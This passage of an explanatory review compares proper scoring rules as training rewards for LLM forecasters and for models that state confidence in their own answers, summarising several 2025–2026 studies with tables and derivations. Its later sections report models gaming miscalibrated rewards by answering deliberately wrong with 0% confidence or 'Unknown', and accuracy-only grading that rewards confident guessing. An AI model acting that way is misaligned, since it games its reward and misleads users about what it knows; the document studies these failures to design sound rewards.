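| 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.0020 |

Under the log score, worse errors get stronger corrections. Under the Brier score, the correction is strongest when a classifier gives the wrong answer a probability of 2/3 and weakens above that, so a classifier that is 99.9% sure of something false learns almost nothing from its mistake. This helps if the recorded outcome is wrong, but it slows the correction of real overconfidence.

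Some developers therefore add the two losses together. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) argues that the log term corrects confident mistakes while the Brier term keeps a few mislabelled examples from dominating. *SanSi* (Gan, Lee and Kang, 2026) uses the same sum. But the gradient of this sum with respect to the logit is (p − y)·(1 + 2p(1 − p)). For a forecast of 0.999 when the label is 0, that is 1.001, nearly all of it from the log term. Adding the Brier score strengthens the corrections to moderate forecasts without weakening the effect of a wrong label.

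### When the model samples several answers

A model that reasons in words states its probability as text, so the training algorithm can't differentiate the score through the stated number. Most of the work discussed here uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) instead. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the algorithm computes each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

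Suppose the model samples four answers to one question and the event happens.

| Forecast | Advantage under the Brier score | Advantage under the log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.17 | −1.31 |
| 0.05 | −0.11 | −0.39 |
| 0.10 | −0.02 | +0.30 |
| 0.30 | +0.30 | +1.40 |

When the event happens, the two rules have opposite effects on the forecast of 0.10. The log score penalises 0.02 so heavily that 0.10 scores better than the group's average, so training makes it more likely. Under the Brier score, training makes it slightly less likely. If the true probability is 0.05, a forecast of 0.05 has the highest average advantage under both rules once we also count the cases where the event doesn't happen. Both rules therefore train the model towards the same forecast, but a model with limited training may stop at a different forecast under each rule before reaching it.

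Large rewards and penalties can also make training unstable. The forecasting company Mantic trained OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B on about 10,000 questions, as described in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*. Training was more stable with the Brier score than with the log score, possibly because the Brier score is bounded and gives less noisy gradients. Training with the Brier score still raised the model's average Metaculus baseline score, which is a log score, from 38.6 to 45.8.

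### Five rules and one base model

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* reports the most direct test of whether the scoring rule matters. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B five times, changing only the reward. They used 7,076 questions for training and 965 for testing, all drawn from news events between July 2024 and January 2026. Each question asked whether something would happen by a date 7 to 90 days away, and the answer was yes for 28.5% of the test questions.

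The scoring rules were the log, Brier and spherical scores and two rules from the beta family. Beta(2,8) puts over 90% of its weight on thresholds below 0.4, and Beta(8,8) puts 90% of its weight between 0.3 and 0.7. All forecasts were clipped to between 0.001 and 0.999.

Each model answered every test question five times. Calibration error below is the average gap between forecasts and observed frequencies, after sorting the forecasts into ten bins. Ranking ability is the chance that an event that happened received a higher forecast than one that didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

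| Training reward | Brier loss | Log loss | Calibration error | Ranking ability | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.5132 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.5185 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.5273 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.5223 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.5536 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |
| None | 0.1861 | 0.5585 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |

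Training under each rule lowered the Brier loss by a statistically significant amount. The log and Brier rewards each produced the model that scored best under that rule, but the two models' Brier losses differed by only 0.0005.

The Beta(8,8) model is the clear outlier, and its weight function suggests why. The weight at a threshold of 0.1 is less than a thousandth of the weight at 0.5, so the model gains almost nothing by distinguishing a 5% chance from a 15% chance. Most of the events didn't happen, so that distinction probably mattered for many questions. Merkle and Steyvers called this problem "practically non-strict".

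The model trained on a rule did not always score best under that rule. The Beta(8,8) model came last of the five trained models even under Beta(8,8). The Brier-trained model beat the spherical-trained model under the spherical score, and the log-trained model beat the Beta(2,8) model under Beta(2,8). Patton warned that the same can happen when models are fitted to limited data.

But most of these rankings are fragile. When Turtel and colleagues scored one answer per question instead of five, the Beta(2,8) model had the lowest Brier and log losses, and the spherical-trained model came first under the spherical score. The Beta(8,8) model was still last under its own rule.

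### Similar scores from different errors

Two forecasters with the same Brier loss can be wrong in different ways. Ville Satopää and colleagues published a method in 2021 that divides the difference between two forecasters' Brier losses into three parts:

- *Bias* is a tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low on average.
- *Information* is variation in the forecasts that goes along with the outcomes.
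- *Noise* is variation in the forecasts that is unrelated to the outcomes.

The method assumes a statistical model based on normal distributions, so the parts are estimates. The next table shows how much each part contributed to the improvement over the untrained model, as a percentage of that model's estimated Brier loss.

| Training reward | Less bias | Less noise | More information | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
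| Log | 6.06 | 2.60 | 1.29 | 9.95 |
| Brier | 5.75 | 0.44 | 3.70 | 9.89 |
| Spherical | 6.35 | −0.38 | 2.16 | 8.13 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.63 | 0.36 | 1.90 | 8.89 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.73 | −1.57 | 3.68 | 5.84 |

The log and Brier rewards led to nearly the same total improvement. After correcting bias, the log-trained model gained mostly by becoming less noisy and the Brier-trained model by using more information.

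Combining several answers removes some of the noise in a model's forecasts. Taking the median of five answers lowered the Brier-trained model's Brier loss from 0.1648 to 0.1610 and the log-trained model's from 0.1653 to 0.1627. A user who can collect several answers per question might therefore prefer the Brier-trained model, while one who acts on a single answer might prefer the log-trained model.

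Each row of these tables comes from a single training run, and a different random seed would give somewhat different numbers. Turtel and colleagues therefore trained models three times with the log reward and three times with the Brier reward.

| Training reward | Brier loss in each run | Mean | Log loss in each run | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1638, 0.1644, 0.1670 | 0.1651 | 0.5096, 0.5099, 0.5184 | 0.5126 |
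| Brier | 0.1635, 0.1669, 0.1682 | 0.1662 | 0.5195, 0.5263, 0.5268 | 0.5242 |

The small advantage of Brier training under the Brier score is now a small disadvantage, smaller than the variation between runs. The difference in ranking ability also disappears, with both means at 0.7395. But all three log-trained runs had a lower log loss than any Brier-trained run. If the reward made no difference, this would happen one time in twenty.

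The two training rules still led to different kinds of error. Compared with log training, Brier training gained 2.46 percentage points from information but lost 2.28 from noise and 1.19 from bias. Under the statistical model, each difference has a probability above 99.9% of being in the stated direction, but that figure doesn't cover other base models or questions.

The scoring rule may also not have caused the difference directly. The two models that gained most from information, trained on Brier and Beta(8,8), also wrote the longest answers. The Brier-trained model used more than twice as many tokens as the log-trained one, so it may have gained information by reasoning longer. A test with equal token budgets could separate the two explanations.

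Turtel and colleagues used the same base model, questions and training settings for every reward, although the best settings may differ from one reward to another. Three of the five authors work at Lightning Rod Labs, whose proprietary software produced the questions. The company has an interest in showing that this kind of training works, but no obvious interest in which rule performs best.

A second comparison had the opposite result. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained another open-weight model, GLM-4.5-Air, once with each reward. After 39 training steps, the Brier-trained model did better on both scores, with a Brier loss of 0.673 against 0.687 and a log loss of 1.515 against 1.542. These losses are higher partly because many of the questions had more than two possible answers. So far, neither reward reliably produces the more accurate forecaster.

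The choice of questions may also hide differences between the rules. *Do Your Own Research* uses only questions on which the market price was between 10% and 90% at the cutoff. In that range, the log score's weight is two to six times the Brier score's, compared with about 500 times at a threshold of 0.001. A test of whether the two rewards produce different forecasters should include many long shots.

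### Dividing rewards by their spread

A proper reward doesn't guarantee a calibrated model. Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, note that a Brier reward should produce calibrated forecasters, but that in practice this kind of training degrades calibration. One known cause is that standard GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

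Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7, and half of the model's sampled forecasts are 0.7 and half are 0.8. The rewards below are minus the Brier loss.

| Outcome | Reward for 0.7 | Reward for 0.8 | Advantage of 0.8 | Advantage of 0.8 after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens (70%) | −0.09 | −0.04 | +0.025 | +1 |
| Event does not happen (30%) | −0.49 | −0.64 | −0.075 | −1 |
| Average | −0.21 | −0.22 | −0.005 | +0.4 |

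Before the division, 0.8 has a negative average advantage, as it should, because it loses three times as much when the event doesn't happen as it gains when the event does. The division makes the gain and the loss equal, so the average advantage becomes positive just because the event usually happens.

The last column would be the same under any strictly proper rule, because the higher forecast always scores better when the event happens and worse when it doesn't. More generally, when a group's forecasts are close together, the weight function cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Standard GRPO therefore removes the rules' properness and most of the difference between them. It pushes forecasts up whenever the event is more likely than not, and down otherwise.

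Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found this behaviour. They first simulated questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability, and trained a minimal model with a log reward. With the division, the model ended up forecasting 0.99, the highest value allowed, in every category with a true probability above one half, and 0.01 in every category below it. They then trained a language model, Qwen3-4B, to predict whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a cell.

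| Training method | Calibration error, simulation | Calibration error, genes | Accuracy, simulation | Accuracy, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with division | 0.239 | 0.292 | 75% | 67% |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 75% | 68% |

Accuracy here is the share of forecasts on the correct side of 50%. It hardly changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the problem.

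Ye and colleagues extend the analysis to questions with any number of possible outcomes. Let q(k) be the best probability for outcome k given the evidence the model has found. Let σ(k) be the standard deviation of the rewards its forecasts would earn if k occurred, and let ε be the small constant that prevents division by zero. In a large group, the update then favours the report

q̃(k) = [q(k)/(σ(k) + ε)] / Σ over j of [q(j)/(σ(j) + ε)].

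In the example, the standard deviations are 0.025 if the event happens and 0.075 if it doesn't. Ignoring ε, the target is 28/(28 + 4) = 0.875 instead of 0.7. The target rises as the model moves toward it, reaching 0.93 once half of the model's forecasts are 0.8 and half are 0.9.

The target is correct only if all the standard deviations are equal. With more than two outcomes, the error can also flatten the forecast or shift probability from one outcome to another. Subtracting the average reward of a group of G answers does not cause this error, because it multiplies the expected update by 1 − 1/G and leaves its direction unchanged.

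Ye and colleagues tested the division with both rewards. The untrained model's Brier loss was 0.731.

| Training reward | Division | Brier loss | Log loss | Unusable answers out of 3,188 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | yes | 0.763 | 2.005 | 121 |
| Brier | no | 0.673 | 1.515 | 3 |
| Log | yes | 0.779 | 2.127 | 10 |
| Log | no | 0.687 | 1.542 | 13 |

About half of the gap in Brier loss under the Brier reward came from unusable answers, which received the worst possible score. Under the log reward, unusable answers were equally rare with and without the division, so they cannot explain the gap there. Among usable forecasts, the division did harm mainly by making the probabilities too extreme. It had no significant effect on how often the outcome the model rated most likely turned out to be right.

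The division changed the Brier loss by about 0.09, while switching between the two rewards changed it by only about 0.015. A developer choosing between the Brier and log scores should therefore check the division first. Both Thinking Machines and Turtel et al. leave it out.

### A floor that rewards certainty

In their log-reward runs, Ye and colleagues kept the reward finite by counting any probability below 0.001 as 0.001 when it belonged to the outcome that occurred. They show that the resulting rule is no longer proper.

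Suppose an event has a probability of 0.9995. If it fails to happen, a forecaster who said 0.9995 and one who said 1 both get the floor, ln 0.001 = −6.91. If it happens, the first gets ln 0.9995 = −0.0005 and the second gets 0. The expected rewards are

- honest report: 0.9995 × (−0.0005) + 0.0005 × (−6.91) = −0.00395;
- certainty: 0.9995 × 0 + 0.0005 × (−6.91) = −0.00345.

Claiming certainty scores better because the floor removes its extra penalty. By the same calculation, claiming certainty scores better than an honest forecast whenever the chance of being wrong is below about 0.27%, so the problem also affects some probabilities above the floor. The gain is never more than about 0.001 per question, which is tiny compared with the effect of dividing by the standard deviation. It would still matter to someone who wants the model to distinguish a one-in-500 risk of an accident from no risk.

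For yes/no questions, clipping the stated probability at both ends avoids this. If a forecast of 1 counts as 0.999, the model incurs a loss of −ln 0.999 ≈ 0.001 even when it is right. Honest reporting is then always at least as good as any other report, although all probabilities beyond the same limit get the same score. Turtel and colleagues used this method.

### Finding evidence and reporting it

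A model that searches for its own evidence can miss useful articles or draw the wrong probability from the articles it finds. Ye and colleagues show that its expected shortfall under any strictly proper rule is the sum of two excess losses. The *information gap* is the excess loss from using the best forecast given what the model found instead of the best forecast given everything available by the forecast date. The *reporting gap* is the excess loss from using the model's report instead of the best forecast given what it found.

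For example, suppose a model finds articles that justify a forecast of 0.7 but reports 0.6. In half of such cases the full archive would justify 0.9, and in the other half 0.5. Under the Brier score, the information gap is 0.2² = 0.04 and the reporting gap is 0.1² = 0.01. They add up to the model's average shortfall against a forecaster who had read the full archive, which is (0.3² + 0.1²)/2 = 0.05.

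To find out which gap training had reduced, Ye and colleagues saved the articles that GLM-4.5-Air found before and after training with the Brier reward. They then gave each set to several models that could read the articles but not search for more. The table shows these models' Brier losses.

| Reader | Articles found before training | Articles found after training | No articles |
|---|---|---|---|
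| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, trained | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.649 | 0.638 | 0.763 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.725 |

Every reader's loss was 0.011 to 0.016 lower with the articles the model found after training than with those it found before, so training had made the model better at finding evidence. With the articles held fixed, replacing the untrained reader with the trained one lowered the loss by about 0.06. Better forecasting from the same articles therefore accounted for roughly four fifths of the improvement. Some of that gain didn't depend on evidence, since the trained reader also did better than the untrained one when it saw only the question.

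Evidence about an unlikely event is worth relatively more under the log score, as investigation Y was in the earlier example. A log reward should therefore give a model a stronger incentive to look for such evidence, but Ye and colleagues compared articles only for a model trained with the Brier reward.

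## How should a model be rewarded when it chooses the answer and states its confidence?

When a language model answers a question and states how confident it is, it is forecasting whether its own answer is correct. Unlike a model that forecasts elections, it can influence the outcome, because it chooses the answer. If a developer rewards only the accuracy of the stated confidence, the model can get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting 0% confidence.

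In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that training does lead to this. They trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, on four sets of questions, once with minus the Brier loss as the only reward and once with minus the log loss. Its accuracy ended at 0.03% or less on every set.

Rewarding only correct answers has a different fault. The model should always guess, because a guess may be right and "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining is never optimal when a grader gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

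Leaderboards that rank models by accuracy create the same incentive. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers nearly all of them and gets more than three quarters wrong, but its accuracy is still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which makes far fewer errors because it often abstains.

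### Paying for both

Suppose a developer pays 1 for a correct answer and subtracts k times the Brier loss of the stated confidence. If the model's answer has a chance c of being correct, its expected Brier loss from reporting c is c(1 − c), so its expected reward is

c − k·c(1 − c).

Because the Brier score is proper, the model does best to report c honestly, whatever answer it gives. But it can lower c on purpose, for example by sometimes answering with gibberish. The expected reward must always rise with c so that the model never gains by doing this. The derivative of the expected reward with respect to c is 1 − k + 2kc, which is nonnegative for all c between 0 and 1 only if k is at most 1.

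If k is greater than 1, the model maximizes its expected reward on hard questions by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. This earns exactly 0, while an honest attempt has a negative expected reward when c is below 1 − 1/k, which is 0.5 for k = 2. If the developer subtracts the log loss at full weight instead, the expected reward for an honest attempt is c + c·ln c + (1 − c)·ln(1 − c), which is negative when c is below about 0.65.

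| Chance of being correct | Correctness only | Minus Brier, k = 1 | Minus Brier, k = 2 | Minus log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (giving up) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Tan and colleagues generalise this to any pair of rewards, f(c) for a correct answer and g(c) for a wrong one. If honest reporting is optimal, c·f′(c) + (1 − c)·g′(c) = 0, so the derivative of the expected reward c·f(c) + (1 − c)·g(c) is f(c) − g(c). The model therefore never gains by giving up as long as a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one stated with the same confidence. Under a proper rule, f never falls and g never rises as confidence grows, so the developer only has to check this at 0% confidence. With the Brier loss and k = 2,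 a correct answer stated with 0% confidence earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the reward fails the test.

The bonus for a correct answer must therefore be at least as large as the loss from reporting 0% and being right. That loss is 1 under the Brier score and infinite under the log score, so no finite bonus is enough for the latter. In practice, a small weight on the log loss nearly solves the problem. At a weight of 0.1, choosing an answer known to be wrong and reporting 0% earns a higher expected reward only when the model's best answer has less than about a one in 8,000 chance of being correct.

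### Correctness plus the Brier score

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) introduced the combined reward with k = 1 in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They prove that a model maximises it by giving the answer most likely to be correct and reporting that answer's chance of being correct. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. Like Ye and colleagues, they did not divide rewards by their standard deviation.

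The table compares the resulting model with the untrained one and with a model trained only for correctness. It also includes a second network that Damani and colleagues trained to predict when the correctness-only model was right. The new tasks are six other sets of questions on maths, science and general knowledge.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, new tasks | Calibration error, new tasks |
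|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a second network | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness plus Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model rewarded only for correctness had a Brier loss of 0.37 on HotpotQA, the same as if it had reported 100% confidence every time. The combined reward nearly eliminated the calibration error there and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

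Damani and colleagues also instructed the model trained with the combined reward to write out possible sources of error before stating its confidence. This instruction explains only a small part of the gain in calibration. Giving it to the correctness-only model reduced that model's calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Without the instruction, the model trained with the combined reward still had an error of just 0.09.

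They also tested the log score on an artificial task. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also answer −1 with 0% confidence, though that answer was always wrong. The best prediction was usually far less than 65% likely to be right, so the log score favored answering −1, and the model learned to do that. Its accuracy was 0%, while the model trained with the Brier score reached 34.4%. The log-trained model's Brier loss and calibration error were both zero, so a developer who looked only at those two measures would have preferred it.

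### Giving up on hard questions

The damage from a badly chosen reward can be less obvious on real questions. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct with several combined rewards and measured its accuracy at different levels of difficulty. The questions came from BigMath and DeepMath, which contain maths problems, and from HotpotQA, whose questions had two paragraphs removed at random.

| Reward | BigMath, easy | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard |
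|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 95.4% | 32.3% | 53.1% | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Minus Brier, k = 1 | 95.3% | 31.2% | 51.1% | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Minus Brier, k = 2 | 95.3% | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Minus log, full weight | 93.9% | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Minus log, weight 0.19 | 95.0% | 31.4% | 53.3% | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |

With k = 2, accuracy on HotpotQA fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. Accuracy fell further under the log score at full weight, as expected from its higher threshold for giving up. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence. Neither reward lowered accuracy by more than one point on the original HotpotQA questions, which included all their paragraphs. The model got about 65% of those right, so the rewards gave it less incentive to give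 up.

The last reward in the table is safe because Tan and colleagues converted the stated confidences, which were whole percentages, to values between about 0.5% and 99.5%. The log loss is bounded over that range, and a weight of 0.19 is low enough to meet the condition.

The formula doesn't determine whether a model will learn that giving up earns more reward. The model solved only 32% of hard BigMath problems, below the 50% threshold, yet with k = 2 it kept trying. On DeepMath, the same reward reduced accuracy to zero. Tan and colleagues leave the reason for this difference to future work. One successful training run doesn't show that a reward is safe, but a developer can check the condition at 0% confidence before training.

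### Rewards that favour too much or too little confidence

Many rewards meet the condition, but they treat an imperfect model differently. Tan and colleagues arrange some of them on a scale by whether they penalise overconfidence or underconfidence more. Misreporting reduces the model's reward by the excess loss, which depends on the weight w(t) between the true chance and the stated confidence. If w rises with t, the reward penalises overconfidence more, so it favours a model that errs towards underconfidence.

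One reward at the underconfident end of the scale gives c for a correct answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. Its weight function is 1/(1 − t). If an answer has a 50% chance of being correct, reporting 70% instead of 50% lowers the expected reward by 0.055, and reporting 30% lowers it by 0.032. Under the Brier score, either report lowers it by 0.04. Rewards at the other end have a weight proportional to 1/(1 + kt) for some positive k, and they penalise underconfidence more.

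All these rewards are proper, so a perfect learner would end up with the same confidence under each. In practice, models trained with rewards nearer the overconfident end tended to be more overconfident, across three base models and several sets of questions. The main exception was Qwen 3 4B on DeepMath, which often failed to put its answer in the required format.

The choice of reward can also affect accuracy. On easy DeepMath problems, the reward with weight 1/(1 − t) produced an accuracy of only 33%, compared with 53% for correctness alone, even though a model never gains by giving up under the weighted reward. One possible reason is that the weighted reward gives very little incentive to try a hard question. Raising the chance of being correct from 0 to 10% adds 0.1 to the expected reward under correctness alone, 0.01 under the Brier version with k = 1, and 0.005 under the 1/(1 − t) version.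 A developer can strengthen this incentive by giving more than the minimum reward for a correct answer. This doesn't change the best confidence to report, but it makes calibration a smaller part of the total reward.

### Penalties based on a threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose a different way to discourage guessing. The question itself includes a threshold t, and the model earns 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. If its answer has a chance c of being correct, answering has an expected reward of

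c − (1 − c)·t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t),

so it should answer only when c is above t. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 and 9 for 0.9. Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated because otherwise no single model can be best for every user, unless it is always right. A cautious model does better under high penalties and a bold one under low penalties, but a model that knows the penalty can adjust.

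This penalty is closely related to the combined rewards. Suppose the model states a confidence c and the developer grades it at every threshold at once, counting it as answering wherever t is below c and abstaining elsewhere. If threshold t has weight v(t), the total rewards are

- for a correct answer, ∫ from 0 to c of v(t) dt;
- for a wrong answer, −∫ from 0 to c of v(t)·t/(1 − t) dt.

We can write v(t) as (1 − t)·w(t). The reward for a wrong answer is then −∫ from 0 to c of t·w(t) dt, which is minus the loss under the proper rule with weight function w. The reward for a correct answer is ∫ from 0 to c of (1 − t)·w(t) dt, which is minus that rule's loss plus a constant. The constant is the loss from reporting 0% and being right, so it is the smallest bonus that stops the model from gaining by giving up.

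Setting v(t) = 2(1 − t) gives Damani and colleagues' reward. Weighting all thresholds equally gives a reward of c for a correct answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, which favours underconfidence even though equal weights look neutral. The log score would require v(t) = 1/t, whose total weight near zero is infinite. Tan and colleagues, building on work by Jiayun Wu, Sean Wu and others, prove that every smooth reward meeting their condition is a weighted total of this kind, apart from fixed amounts added for correct and wrong answers.

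### Do models follow a stated threshold?

Averaging over thresholds during training is equivalent to stating one in a prompt only if the model can compare its confidence with the threshold. When Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, the models abstained more often as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored worse than a model that always abstains.

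In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions and found that the prompt's wording affected abstention far more than the penalty did. At a threshold of 0.75, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models more cautious, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points.

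These models barely responded to the threshold even when Moon gave them a candidate answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. Uncertainty about their chances of being correct therefore doesn't fully explain their behavior, and a high abstention rate is weak evidence that a model responds to the penalty for errors.

Other models respond more to an instructed confidence threshold. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Gemma 27B abstained more often when the threshold was higher and when its own confidence was lower. With no threshold in the prompt, it tended to answer unless its confidence was below about 39%.

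Training on thresholds helped only partly in Moon's experiments. When Moon trained OLMo 3 7B at two thresholds, it did not respond consistently to other thresholds. When Moon trained it at four thresholds, it answered less often as the threshold rose. It still failed a test fixed in advance, mainly because its decisions often differed from the rule it was trained on.

A developer can instead ask the model for a probability and apply the threshold outside the model. Raising the threshold then can't increase the number of answers. But this method needs calibrated probabilities. When Moon fitted the calibration on one set of questions and applied it to another, a threshold of 0.75 gave worse results than simply offering the model the option to abstain.

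### Later rewards

*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, October 2026) trains the model to state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. The reward is correctness minus the Brier loss, minus a further penalty. The penalty is a multiple of the squared gap between the two confidences when the answer is correct, and a multiple of the squared confidence in the reasoning when it is wrong. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B trained on maths problems. The new tasks test reasoning and factual knowledge.

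| Training reward | Accuracy, maths | Calibration error, maths | Accuracy, new tasks | Calibration error, new tasks | Brier loss, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 0.42 | 51.4% | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Correctness only | 66.6% | 0.32 | 47.2% | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Threshold-based | 66.0% | 0.17 | 51.4% | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Correctness plus Brier | 66.0% | 0.16 | 51.0% | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.15 | 51.6% | 0.17 | 0.23 |

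RL-ARC had the lowest calibration error on both kinds of task, but its reward is no longer proper. Suppose both multiples are 1 and an answer has a 50% chance of being correct. The model then does best by reporting 40% for the answer and 20% for the reasoning. Another of Lee and Lee's results suggests that this bias toward low confidence isn't why RL-ARC reduces overconfidence. They tried the penalty for wrong answers alone. A perfect learner would avoid that penalty by always reporting 0% for its reasoning, and its confidence in its answers would be unaffected. But for Qwen2.5-7B, this version lowered calibration error on new tasks from 0.20 to 0.15, slightly better than the full method's 0.16. So the improvement seems to come from how the model learns rather than from which reports maximize the reward.

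Another variant lets the model give several answers, each with its own confidence. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) set the reward to the number of correct answers minus the average Brier loss. On a medical task where several diagnoses could be correct, their model gave an average of 0.77 correct diagnoses per set of three. Sampling three separate responses from a model trained to give one answer yielded an average of 0.65 correct diagnoses and used almost three times as much text. But the single-answer model was more accurate when only one diagnosis counted, at 55% against 43%.

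### What the stated confidence refers to

The combined reward encourages a model to honestly report the chance that the grader will mark its answer correct, which can differ from the chance that the answer is true. Damani and colleagues graded HotpotQA by exact text match, which can reject a correct answer that is worded differently. If a grader rejects a tenth of correct answers and never accepts a wrong one, a model that is 90% sure of its answer should report 81%. If a grader accepts plausible falsehoods, the reward encourages the model to state them confidently.

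These errors can be large. Moon compared three automatic graders with human-checked labels on 240 replies. A language model agreed with the labels in 97.1% of cases, while a grader that searched for matching text agreed in only 83.8%.

Even with a perfect grader, the proofs apply only to a model that has found the best policy for the questions it trained on. Damani and colleagues added up the confidences that the model they trained on HotpotQA gave to conflicting answers to the same question. The total was about 1 on HotpotQA, as it should be, but often higher on other tasks.

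The calibration errors on new tasks also look less impressive when compared with stating the same confidence every time. A model that is right about half the time could report 50% for every answer and have a Brier loss of about 0.25. On new tasks, Damani and colleagues' model trained on HotpotQA did better than that, with a loss of 0.21, but their model trained on maths problems did worse, with a loss of 0.28. In Lee and Lee's table, only RL-ARC did better than 0.25, and with Qwen2.5-7B even RL-ARC's loss was 0.26. A user who knew a model's average accuracy on a new task would sometimes do better to use that number for every answer than to rely on the model's stated confidence.
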